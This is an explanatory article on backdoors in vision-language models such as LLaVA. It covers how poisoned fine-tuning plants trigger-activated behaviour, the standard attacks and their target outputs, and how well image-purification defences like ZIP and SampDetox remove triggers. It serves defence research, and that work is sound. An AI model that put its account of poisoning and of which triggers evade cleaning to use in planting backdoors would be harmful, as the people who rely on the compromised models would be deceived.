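# Inference-time defences against backdoors in vision-language models

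## What is a backdoor in a vision-language model, and what can be done at inference time?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and produces text in reply. VLMs caption photographs and answer questions about them, and developers are adapting them to driving and medical diagnosis. A backdoor in a VLM is behaviour that an attacker plants during training, so that the model gives an answer the attacker chose in advance when the image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model answers normally on all other images, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. Inference-time defences act on each input while the model is in use and leave the model's weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged.

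### How a VLM turns an image into text

Most open VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder converts the image into a list of feature vectors. A connector, also called an adapter or projector, is a small trained module that converts those features into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same size as the ones that represent words. The language model reads the visual tokens alongside the question and writes the reply.

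LLaVA-1.5, the usual test model in research on VLM backdoors, is a simple example. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced it with a two-layer connector and a CLIP encoder, a vision network that learned to match images with captions. The encoder cuts an image of 336 × 336 pixels into patches of 14 × 14, 24 along each side and 576 in all, and produces one feature vector per patch. *Imp* (2024), which builds on the same design, describes how the connector then converts the 576 vectors to the size of word embeddings, the system joins them to the embedded instruction, and the language model generates its response token by token.

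In LLaVA-1.5, each visual token corresponds to one patch of the image, so a researcher who finds a suspicious token knows where in the picture to look. Other models combine several patches into each token. Qwen3-VL compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into a single token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches. Average pooling then reduces these to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), so each token covers 56 × 56 pixels. In such models, a small trigger shares its token with many clean pixels around it. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from several levels of the vision encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model, as *Counting Circuits* (2026) explains, so blanking a visual token at the input does not by itself remove everything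 the model receives about that part of the image.

Write *x* for the image, *q* for the question and *o*ₖ for the *k*-th token of the reply. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the image, the question and what it has already written, and the probability of a whole reply of *K* tokens is the product:

$$p(o_{1:K}\mid x,q)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(o_k\mid o_{<k},x,q)$$

The image influences this product through attention, the operation by which each token in the language model draws information from other tokens. A model has many layers, and each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. In one head, the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

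$$\alpha_{i,j}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(t_iW_Q)(t_jW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here *t*ᵢ and *t*ⱼ are the current vectors for the two tokens, *W*_Q and *W*_K are matrices that the model learned in training, and *d*ₖ is the size of the vectors inside the head. The fraction is a relevance score. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to one.

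That last property matters for backdoors. Suppose a head attends to two words and one visual token, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If something in the image raises the visual token's score from 0 to 5, its weight rises to about 94%, and the words' weights fall to about 5% and 2% even though their scores haven't changed. A defender can use the same arithmetic by adding a very large negative number to the visual token's score, which reduces its weight to practically zero and leaves almost all the weight to the words.

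### What a backdoor is and how it gets in

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the threat for image classifiers. A user who lacks the computing power to train a network outsources the training, then accepts the returned network if it is accurate enough on held-out images. Gu and colleagues showed that a malicious trainer can pass this test and still deliver a network that misbehaves on inputs of the trainer's choosing. Their street-sign classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs when a sticker was on the sign. The backdoor survived retraining on Swedish signs, after which the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

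The definition for VLMs has the same two halves. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, write *f* for the backdoored model, Θ for the trigger and ⊕ for the act of adding it to an image:

$$f(x,q)=o,\qquad f(x\oplus\Theta,q)=o^{*}$$

where *o* is the normal output and *o*\* is the attacker's. The question *q* is the same on both sides. Only the image has changed.

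Attackers usually plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, the extra round of training that adapts a general model to a particular job. A fine-tuning set for a VLM consists of images, questions and answers. In a poisoned set, some of the images contain the trigger, and the matching answers contain the attacker's output. The training procedure can be standard. It trains the model to reproduce the answers in the data, and in the poisoned examples the trigger is the best predictor of the answer, so the model learns that association along with the intended task.

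Fine-tuning services make it easy to plant a backdoor, because they let customers upload their own data and adapt a model without handling its weights. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, point out that the provider then trains on user-submitted or crowdsourced data over which it has little or no control. Their attacker only contributes data. Zhang and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who runs the whole fine-tuning process and hands over the finished model. This attacker can alter only the connector or small add-on matrices known as LoRA modules, which are the parts that fine-tuning is meant to change. Zhang and colleagues reason that the vision encoder and the language model are public, so the recipient can compare them with the official files and would notice tampering. The recipient also controls the software that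 runs the model, which is where an inference-time defence operates.

Comparing files with the official ones helps only if the official files are clean. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that poison a shared vision encoder, so that every model built on it inherits the problem even though its language model is unaltered.

How much poisoned data a backdoor needs depends on the trigger. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of twelve attack methods, poisoned about 1% of the fine-tuning data for LLaVA-1.5 to try to make the model refuse to answer. A faint overlay across the image succeeded on 97.3% of triggered inputs. A small patch never succeeded at that poisoning rate, but reached 99.3% when 5% of the data was poisoned. In their main tests of a defence, Zhang and colleagues poisoned half of a set of 3,000 examples, which produces backdoors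 that fire almost every time.

### The standard test attacks

Defence papers tend to test their methods against the same few attacks, which differ mostly in how visible the trigger is and how much of the image it covers.

BadNet, named after the work of Gu and colleagues, uses the simplest trigger, a small patch in a fixed place, such as a coloured square in a corner. Blended faintly overlays a second picture on the whole image. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) introduced it and found that accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model. Zhang and colleagues use a faint Hello Kitty as the overlay.

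ISSBA and WaNet use triggers designed to be hard for people to see. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, developed ISSBA, whose trigger is invisible noise that differs from one image to the next, because many earlier defences relied on every poisoned image carrying the same pattern. WaNet bends the image very slightly and adds nothing to it. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, asked people to tell triggered images from clean ones. The participants got 28% of the WaNet images wrong, compared with 2.6% to 7.7% for four older kinds of trigger.

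These four attacks come from image classification, where the output is a single label, while TrojVLM and VLOOD target models that write sentences. In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a small patch that makes the model insert a set phrase into an otherwise faithful description of the image. VLOOD has the same effect, but Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data*, assumed an attacker who has the model but not its training data. On the Flickr8k captioning set, the VLOOD phrase appeared in 99.9% of captions for triggered images and in none for clean ones.

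Zhang and colleagues used the same target phrase, "You have been hacked lol," for all six attacks. BadNet, Blended, ISSBA and WaNet replace the answer with this phrase, while TrojVLM and VLOOD insert it into an otherwise sensible answer.

A fixed phrase is convenient for researchers because a program can count it, but attackers may have other goals. *BackdoorVLM* covers refusal, in which the trigger makes the model refuse to answer, and jailbreaks, in which the trigger bypasses the model's safety training. It also covers two kinds of wrong description, in which the model either swaps one concept for another in a fluent sentence or describes an entirely different picture chosen by the attacker. Some of these goals are harder to achieve than others. The overlay that produced refusals 97.3% of the time in LLaVA-1.5 produced the intended concept swap only 70.2% of the time. A defence's success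 against a fixed phrase is therefore weaker evidence that it will work against wrong descriptions, which are also harder for a user to notice.

The trigger can also be in the text. *BackdoorVLM* found text triggers far more reliable than image triggers. When an attack combined the two, the text trigger accounted for most of the effect, and for refusals the image trigger alone had a success rate of zero. Cleaning the image or masking visual tokens does not remove a text trigger.

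### Triggers and adversarial perturbations

Backdoor triggers resemble adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that cause a model to make mistakes, and people sometimes confuse the two. An adversarial perturbation exploits a weakness in a model that nobody has poisoned; Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". A trigger works because the model was trained to respond to it, so the same patch does not produce the backdoor behaviour in a clean copy.

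An attacker typically needs the model's parameters or gradients (which show how the output changes as each pixel changes) to find an adversarial perturbation. Rong and colleagues note that customers of a fine-tuning service don't have this access, whereas a patch doesn't require it. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if researchers solved the problem of adversarial inputs, because neural networks are supposed to recognise features of an input and treat them specially.

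### What a defender can do, and when

Nguyen and Tran sort defences by whether they act during training, on the finished model before deployment, or on inputs once the model is running.

A defender who controls the training can filter the data. Rong and colleagues' method, Believe Your Eyes, fine-tunes a model on the suspect data, discards examples on which the model's attention is abnormally concentrated, and fine-tunes again. The defender can also change the training procedure so that the model never properly learns to associate the trigger with the target, as *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) does. Someone who receives a finished model from elsewhere can do neither, but can try to repair the weights, typically by retraining on clean data. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, lists full access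 to the model and a small clean dataset as the usual requirements for this.

Inference-time defence leaves the backdoor in the weights and tries to keep it from firing. Four operations are available, and they can be combined.

| Operation | What the defender changes | Access the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and block | Nothing in the input; the system withholds the answer | Repeated queries, or the model's internal attention weights, depending on the method |
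| Clean the image | The pixels, before the vision encoder sees them | The image; often a separate model that can rebuild images |
| Mask visual tokens | The tokens, or the attention that other tokens pay to them | The model's internals while it runs |
| Alter the question | The text that accompanies the image | The prompt and the reply |

STRIP, an older detector for image classifiers, only needs to query the model. As Li and colleagues describe it, the defender overlays various other images on the suspicious one and checks how much the predictions vary. They vary erratically for a clean image, but an image with a strong trigger keeps producing the same label. Li and colleagues argue that this works only if the trigger does not depend on the image it sits in, and they designed ISSBA to break that assumption.

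A defender can clean an image simply by blurring or rotating it. More elaborate methods deliberately damage the image and then use a generative model to restore it, hoping to keep the scene but remove the trigger. These methods work on the image before it reaches the VLM, so a customer who can access the model only through a provider's interface can use them. The same customer can also reword the question. Masking tokens, however, requires intervening between the layers of the language model, which a commercial interface does not normally allow.

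CleanSight, Zhang and colleagues' defence, combines detection with masking. It compares the attention weights for each input with those from 200 clean examples, and masks visual tokens only in inputs that look abnormal. So a defence may need some trusted data even if it works without retraining.

### How to tell whether a defence works

The main measure in this literature is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. When that output is a fixed phrase, as in the TrojVLM experiments, an ASR of 0.999 means that 999 out of 1,000 replies contain the exact phrase. *BackdoorVLM* also reports how often the attacker's output appears without any trigger, a rate that should be near zero for a well-made backdoor.

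Clean utility measures the quality of a model's answers on inputs without a trigger, and poisoned utility measures it on triggered inputs, judged against the answer the model should have given. For questions about images, researchers use an accuracy score based on several people's answers. For captions, they mostly use CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written captions and can exceed 100. CIDEr is sensitive to style. In *BackdoorVLM*, the score of Qwen2.5-VL, a predecessor of Qwen3-VL, rose from 37.6 to about 138 after fine-tuning, largely because the model had learned to phrase captions in the expected way. It is therefore safest to compare CIDEr scores between versions of the same fine-tuned model.

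Poisoned utility needs careful interpretation for TrojVLM and VLOOD. Lyu, Pang and colleagues delete the target phrase before scoring the rest of the reply, so a backdoored model can score well without any defence.

Detectors are measured by their true positive rate, the share of triggered inputs they flag, and their false positive rate, the share of clean inputs they flag by mistake. AUROC summarises the two rates over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. If one image in 10,000 carries a trigger, a detector that flags 1% of clean images raises about a hundred false alarms for every real trigger.

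A defence can easily achieve a low ASR if it doesn't also have to preserve correct answers. Suppose a backdoored model answers 65 of 100 clean questions correctly and gives the attacker's phrase on all of 100 triggered images. Replacing every image with a blank rectangle brings the ASR to zero, since no trigger reaches the model. But the model then has to guess from the question alone, and perhaps 35 of every 100 answers are right, whether or not the original image contained a trigger. Blocking every input also brings the ASR to zero, but the model then answers no questions. A defence is useful only if it lowers the ASR while keeping clean utility near 65% and bringing poisoned utility back towards that level.

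Milder versions of this appear in real results. Zhang and colleagues applied a defence that flips, shrinks and rotates the image to a model with an ISSBA backdoor on Flickr8k. The ASR fell from 92.1% to 8.2%, but the CIDEr score on clean images also fell, from 131.5 to 72.4. They found that in cases like this, the backdoored model was often producing the attacker's phrase on clean images. Their own method also loses clean performance if they remove its detector and prune tokens from every input. Against BadNet on VQAv2, a standard question-answering set, the clean score drops from 62.6 to 52.5, while the ASR is zero with or without the detector.

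## Can the trigger be removed by cleaning the image?

Cleaning an image stops a backdoor only if it damages the trigger more than the scene. Researchers first tried this on image classifiers, where several methods cut the attack success rate (ASR) to a few per cent. When they applied similar methods to VLMs, most triggers still worked.

### Blurring, shrinking and rotating

The simplest cleaning methods damage the whole image slightly. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. ShrinkPad shrinks the image and pads it back to its original size, so the trigger ends up smaller and in a different place. A defender can also flip or rotate the image, or add random noise.

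Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, tested blurring on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. When the trigger was a single coloured pixel, a weak blur left the attack success rate (ASR) at 99.4%. A stronger blur cut it to 3.5%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 93.7% to 65.6%.

The size of the trigger matters too. The same strong blur, which averages over 3 × 3 pixels, can wipe out a single pixel but barely changes the inside of an icon. When Sun and colleagues applied it to 224 × 224 photographs of faces with 15 × 15 icons as triggers, the ASR was still 89.4% on average.

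A range of other transformations tested on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. Weak ones, such as a horizontal flip, did not reduce the ASR, and those strong enough to reduce it lowered clean accuracy too much. One remedy is to fine-tune the model until it stays accurate on transformed images, but that requires clean data and access to the weights.

### Masking patches and restoring them

Sun and colleagues propose BDMAE, which tries to find the trigger and replace only that part of the image. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images. The autoencoder divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and can usually restore the content when 75% of them are hidden.

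BDMAE hides a random 75% of the patches, fills them in with an autoencoder, and repeats this with 25 different masks. It then gives each patch two suspicion scores. The image score measures how much the restored patch differs from the original. It uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and texture in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. A trigger is unrelated to the scene around it, so the autoencoder tends to replace it with ordinary background, and the similarity there is low.

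The label score measures how often the classifier changes its answer when a patch is hidden:

$$S^{(l)}=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{k=1}^{25} m_{k}\,\bigl(1-\mathbb{I}[\hat y=\hat y_{k}]\bigr)$$

Here *m*ₖ is the *k*-th mask, with a 1 for each hidden patch and a 0 for each visible one, and *ŷ* and *ŷ*ₖ are the labels for the original image and the *k*-th restoration. The indicator 𝕀 equals 1 when the two labels agree, so only masks that change the label add to the score.

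These scores are noisy, so BDMAE refines them over ten rounds. In each round it hides a group of high-scoring patches, favouring adjacent ones because most triggers are in one piece. If the label changes, BDMAE raises the scores of those patches slightly, and otherwise it lowers them. It then averages the two scores and replaces only the patches above a threshold with restored content.

With a large autoencoder, this worked very well on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 91.1% on triggered images and 92.7% on clean ones, compared with 93.3% on clean images without the defence. But on a set of larger images in 100 classes, clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 69.5%. Sun and colleagues designed BDMAE only for triggers that cover a small area. For a trigger that covers the whole image, they suggest transforming the image first.

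### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model learns to generate images by reversing a gradual process of corruption. The forward process adds random noise in small steps, and a single formula gives the result after *t* steps:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\qquad \bar\alpha_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\beta_i)$$

Here *x*₀ is the original image, ε is Gaussian noise drawn separately for each pixel, and β*ᵢ* sets how much noise step *i* adds. ᾱ*ₜ* starts near 1 and falls towards 0. When it is 0.9, the image keeps about 95% of its contrast and the noise has a strength of 0.32. At 0.5, the figures are 71% and 0.71, and at 0.1 they are 32% and 0.95.

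The reverse process uses a neural network, ε_θ, that estimates the noise in a given image. Each step subtracts part of the estimate and adds a little fresh noise *z* of strength σ*ₜ*:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z,\qquad \alpha_t=1-\beta_t$$

The model generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and repeating this step until the noise is gone. To purify an existing picture, the defender stops the forward process partway and runs the reverse process from there. The network fills in the lost detail with detail typical of its training images. The defence assumes that triggers are not typical of those images and that nobody has planted a backdoor in the diffusion model itself.

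The difficulty is that noise affects the scene and the trigger alike. Suppose the trigger changes the image by *r*. After *t* steps the noisy image contains √ᾱ*ₜ*(*x*₀ + *r*), so both parts have faded by the same factor. Yang, Jia and colleagues, in *SampDetox*, proved that the noisy versions of a clean image and its triggered copy get closer with every step. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For one image and its triggered copy, the forward formula gives the divergence directly:

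$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{2\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,\lVert r\rVert^2$$

where ‖*r*‖² is the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. A vivid patch therefore takes more noise to drown than a faint patch of the same size. A faint overlay can take as much noise as a small vivid patch, because its changes add up over the whole picture. But the formula also holds when *r* is the difference between two photographs of different things, so enough noise will eventually hide the scene as well. Purification depends on finding a noise level that hides the trigger and still leaves enough of the scene for the network to rebuild.

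### From DiffPure to SampDetox

DiffPure, the simplest version, adds noise to the whole image up to a fixed level and then runs the reverse process. It was designed for adversarial perturbations, but May, Tatro and colleagues (2023) tested it on classifiers with BadNet backdoors in *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks*. They stopped the forward process after 10%, 20% or 30% of its 1,000 steps.

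| Images | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ASR 90%, clean loss 5 | ASR 14%, clean loss 5 | ASR 11%, clean loss 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ASR 42%, clean loss 13 | ASR 1%, clean loss 31 | ASR 0%, clean loss 47 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ASR 99%, clean loss 2 | ASR 47%, clean loss 2 | ASR 9%, clean loss 13 |

Clean loss is the fall in accuracy on clean images, in percentage points. No single setting works well on all three datasets. At 20% noise, the trigger rarely worked on the CIFAR-100 model, but accuracy had fallen by 31 points. The Tiny ImageNet model lost almost no accuracy at the same noise level, but the trigger still worked nearly half the time.

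Sun and colleagues also tested DiffPure, using only 500 images per dataset because diffusion is slow. It reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99.0% to about 16%, but it often invented content. In photographs of faces, for example, it altered expressions and features that the classifier needed to recognise the person.

May and colleagues' method, Sancdifi, applies strong noise only where a trigger is likely to be. It finds these places with saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to a particular label. To make the maps, it covers random parts of the image 2,000 times and records how the classifier's output changes. It makes one map for each of the five most probable labels and marks the top 5% of pixels in each. It then adds 300 steps of noise to the marked pixels and rebuilds them while holding the other pixels fixed. A second pass, with 100 steps, treats the remaining pixels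 in case the trigger covers the whole image.

On CIFAR-100, Sancdifi and DiffPure both reduced the ASR for BadNet to 1%, but Sancdifi lowered clean accuracy by 10 points and DiffPure by 31. For a faint trigger spread over the whole image, Sancdifi's ASR was 84% without the second pass and 20% with it. Clean accuracy also depended on how well the diffusion model suited the images. When May and colleagues replaced the model trained on CIFAR-100 with one trained on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, the loss of clean accuracy rose from 10 points to 24.

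ZIP takes a different route. Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, first blur the image or remove its colour, and then use a diffusion model to restore what this took away. Write *A* for the blur. In a simple case, *A* averages each 8 × 8 block of pixels, and a second operation, *A*†, copies each average back to all 64 pixels of its block. Any image is then the sum of a blocky version and the fine detail that the blocky version lacks:

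$$x=A^{\dagger}A\,x+(I-A^{\dagger}A)\,x$$

ZIP keeps the blocky version of the suspicious image and generates new detail. The diffusion model starts from pure noise, and at every reverse step ZIP corrects the current image *x*ₜ as follows:

$$\hat x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,A^{\dagger}x^{A}+(I-A^{\dagger}A)\,x_t+A^{\dagger}A\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t$$

Here *x*ᴬ is the blurred input and ε*ₜ* is the network's estimate of the noise. The first term pulls the coarse content towards the input, and the middle term keeps the detail the diffusion model has generated so far. The last term adds enough noise to the coarse content to match the current step.

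An exact correction would also subtract √ᾱ*ₜ* *A*†*Ap*, the blocky version of the trigger *p*. The defender doesn't know *p*, so Shi and colleagues leave this term out. They argue that √ᾱ*ₜ* is tiny in the early reverse steps and that triggers are usually faint compared with the image. They add a refinement for the later steps.

The omission does little harm when the trigger consists of fine detail, because the blur destroys it. But if the trigger is a solid patch 30 pixels wide, the 8 × 8 blocks inside it keep its colour after averaging, and the formula carries that colour into the restored image. *BDFirewall* (2025), which proposes a competing method, attributes ZIP's failures to treating every kind of trigger the same way.

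SampDetox adapts its cleaning to the trigger. Yang and colleagues began by applying ten attacks to CIFAR-10 images and measuring two properties of each triggered image. Visibility was (1 − SSIM)/2, where SSIM measures the structural similarity of the clean and triggered versions. Robustness was the share of random noise they could mix into the image before the model stopped giving the attacker's label. Triggers with a visibility below 0.13 all had a robustness below 0.18, and the more robust triggers were all easy to see.

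SampDetox works in two stages. It first adds light noise to the whole image and removes it with a diffusion model, which should destroy faint triggers. It then compares the result with the original, pixel by pixel. The diffusion model should restore ordinary regions accurately and visible triggers poorly, so a mismatch indicates where a trigger may be. SampDetox adds strong noise at those places and runs the diffusion model again. If the diffusion model accurately restores a visible trigger, such as a coloured square, after the light noise, the second stage finds no mismatch there and does not target the trigger.

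### Label changes as a sign of poisoning

Repeated purification can also show whether an image carried a trigger. *DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) uses this to clean training data. It puts each image through several rounds of noise and reconstruction, collects the images from the last few reverse steps of every round, and labels them all with a classifier trained on the suspect data.

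The predicted label of an image with a trigger should change from the attacker's target to the true label once the trigger is gone, while that of a clean image should stay the same. DataElixir counts how often the second most common label appears among the collected images, and treats the original as suspicious if that count passes a threshold. If nearly all the predicted labels agree with each other but not with the dataset label, it treats the image as poisoned, because the first round has probably already removed the trigger.

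Purification can also damage a clean image until the classifier mislabels it, so a changed label doesn't prove that the image contained a trigger. Zhou and colleagues address these false alarms by comparing labels across many images. Images with the attacker's target label originally showed many different things, so after purification their labels scatter over many classes. The labels of images that DataElixir flagged by mistake scatter much less. This comparison needs a whole dataset, whereas a defender who receives one image at a time has only that image's label changes. A VLM that answers in sentences also has no fixed set of labels to count.

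### Results on vision-language models

Zhang and colleagues compared five image cleaners in their work on CleanSight. They planted backdoors in the connector of LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested the model on answering questions from VQAv2 and captioning everyday photographs from COCO. The table gives ASRs in per cent. "Spatial" combines flipping, shrinking and rotating.

| Cleaner | BadNet, VQAv2 | Blended, VQAv2 | ISSBA, VQAv2 | WaNet, VQAv2 | BadNet, COCO | Blended, COCO | ISSBA, COCO | WaNet, COCO |
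|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 |
| Blur | 100 | 100 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 84.8 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.2 |
| Spatial | 82.8 | 97.7 | 100 | 92.6 | 31.3 | 87.5 | 43.8 | 59.4 |
| BDMAE | 88.3 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 27.0 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| SampDetox | 94.5 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 40.6 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 87.5 |
| ZIP | 80.5 | 84.8 | 74.2 | 7.0 | 34.3 | 65.2 | 54.7 | 5.9 |

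The clearest success is ZIP against WaNet. The ASR was 7.0% on VQAv2, 5.9% on COCO, and lower still on two other datasets. WaNet's warping mostly changes fine detail, which ZIP discards from its input.

Cleaning also worked better for captions than for questions against BadNet. On COCO, four of the five methods reduced BadNet's ASR to 27–41%. It is unclear why captions were easier. The advantage was smaller against Blended, where the lowest ASR on COCO was 65.2%.

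The defences lowered scores on clean images by widely varying amounts. In the VQAv2 tests, ZIP lowered the BadNet model's clean score only from 62.9 to 59.4, while BDMAE lowered it to 29.3. On the WaNet model, which scored 68.1 without a defence, the spatial transformations lowered the clean score to 12.2 and BDMAE lowered it to 5.7. Some of this drop may come from the backdoor being triggered by clean images, as Zhang and colleagues observed in a similar case. Rotating and resizing an image shifts its pixels slightly, and a model trained to react to slight warping might react to that too.

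ZIP also sometimes reduced performance on clean images. On OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, it cut the TrojVLM model's clean score from 52.7 to 16.0 and still left the ASR at 80.5%.

ZIP's effectiveness depended heavily on the VLM. Its best results against patches and overlays were on InstructBLIP, where the ASR fell to 28.3% for BadNet, 19.6% for Blended and 12.9% for ISSBA, though these models' clean scores also fell by 9 to 14 points. On Qwen2-VL, the ASR after ZIP was still 98.1% for BadNet and 91.0% for Blended. InstructBLIP has an unusual connector, a Q-former, which extracts a set of visual tokens from the encoder's features. That might explain why cleaning helped more on InstructBLIP, but the two models also differ in other ways.

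A second comparison comes from *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026), in which Rong, Huang and colleagues introduce a detector named Trap on Text. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B on data that was 10% poisoned, so that the trigger made the models reply "I can't answer this question." The table gives their results, in per cent, for LLaVA on ScienceQA, a set of science questions.

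| Cleaner | BadNet ASR | Clean accuracy, BadNet model | Blended ASR | Clean accuracy, Blended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 90.2 | 99.7 | 89.9 |
| DiffPure | 78.1 | 81.7 | 77.2 | 82.9 |
| ZIP | 69.3 | 76.8 | 91.1 | 87.1 |
| SampDetox | 90.6 | 83.6 | 95.9 | 82.5 |

ZIP's 69.3% was the lowest ASR that any cleaner achieved in the whole comparison, which also covered InternVL and IconQA, a set of questions about diagrams. Clean accuracy fell by as much as 14 points. Rong and colleagues also average clean accuracy with the share of attacks that failed, and on this combined score SampDetox did worse than no defence in five of their eight tests.

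A lower ASR also doesn't mean that the model answers correctly again. Neither comparison gives poisoned utility for each cleaner, although Zhang and colleagues say it "typically drops close to zero" for methods that alter pixels.

### Why patches and overlays survive

In an earlier test, *BadToken* (2025), which introduces a backdoor attack on VLMs, used ZIP to purify triggered images before passing them to a backdoored LLaVA. In one example, the backdoor made the model describe two dogs as two cats. ZIP weakened the attack but did not stop it, possibly because the purified images still contained recognisable traces of the trigger, especially when it was a patch.

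This casts doubt on an assumption behind ZIP. Shi and colleagues reason that a diffusion model won't rebuild triggers because they are unlikely to appear in its training images. That is plausible for random coloured noise, but logos, cartoon characters and plain coloured squares appear in many ordinary pictures, so a good diffusion model should be able to restore them.

These methods also fail against patch triggers in classifiers. *Lite-BD* (2026) tested ZIP and SampDetox on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a BadNet patch backdoor, and the ASR remained at 100% with ZIP and 98.8% with SampDetox. Both methods reduced the ASR to about 5% or 6% against Blended and WaNet.

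Overlays are harder to explain in this way. ZIP cut Blended's ASR to 6.4% on the CIFAR-10 classifier but only to 84.8% on LLaVA in the VQAv2 tests. These figures are not directly comparable, because the images and overlays were different and a large overlay has coarse shapes that survive averaging. In a closer comparison, Zhang and colleagues applied spatial transformations of increasing strength to a backdoored LLaVA and to a backdoored CLIP that they had trained from scratch on poisoned data. The ASR fell for CLIP but hardly changed for LLaVA. They conclude that backdoors in VLMs depend less on exact pixels than on how the language model distributes its attention.

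### How fair were the comparisons?

Both VLM comparisons appear in papers that propose a competing defence and report that it brings the ASR close to zero. *BadToken* proposes an attack, which looks stronger if existing defences fail. None of the research teams had much incentive to find the best settings for the cleaners.

DiffPure's results on classifiers show that the settings matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues chose ZIP's settings by experiment but ran SampDetox with its recommended values: 20 steps of noise for the light stage and 120 for the strong one. Yang and colleagues based SampDetox on a study of 32 × 32 pixel images. If the diffusion model has the usual 1,000 steps, even the strong stage adds only about 12% noise. At 10%, DiffPure left BadNet's ASR at 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on Tiny ImageNet. With stronger noise, SampDetox might remove more triggers from VLM inputs, but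 it would probably also degrade clean images more. Rong and colleagues do not give the settings they used, and neither they nor Zhang and colleagues report how the results change with the level of diffusion noise.

The test of BDMAE is the least fair. Its label score and refinement rounds both depend on a classifier's label changing, which has no direct equivalent when the output is a sentence. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the image score, which uses structural similarity. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the image score is much weaker than the label score on larger images. With a 2 × 2 coloured trigger on a set of 50 ImageNet classes, the image score alone left the ASR at 52.9%, while the label score alone reduced it to 0.3%. Three of the four attacks in the first VLM table also use triggers that cover the whole image, which BDMAE was not designed to handle. Its poor results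 on VQAv2 are therefore little evidence of how well a full adaptation to VLMs could work.

Neither comparison includes Sancdifi. Its saliency maps need a score for each label in a fixed list, so it would face the same problem as BDMAE.

Even so, the main finding looks sound for the methods as published. Two groups used different datasets, target phrases and poisoning rates, and both found that on question-answering tasks with LLaVA, SampDetox left BadNet's ASR above 89% and ZIP left it between about 69% and 86%. ZIP's success against WaNet also shows that Zhang and colleagues had a working implementation of ZIP. Given the results on InstructBLIP and COCO, the evidence is weaker for the broader claim that no form of image cleaning can work on VLMs.

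### Why success against adversarial perturbations may not carry over

DiffCAP (2025) also uses diffusion to clean images for VLMs, but it targets adversarial perturbations, so good results against them would not show that it removes backdoor triggers.

One reason is that triggers can take more noise to remove than adversarial perturbations, which are usually too faint to see, so ‖*r*‖² is small and a little noise can mask them. May and colleagues found that they needed a longer forward process for triggers than DiffPure uses for perturbations. Sun and colleagues attribute the high attack success rates under DiffPure to its being designed for adversarial perturbations, since visible triggers are hard to remove completely with diffusion.

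Attackers fit an adversarial perturbation to a particular model, and small random changes to the image can stop it from working. But a backdoored model has learned its trigger from many different images, so a degraded copy of the trigger may still activate the backdoor.

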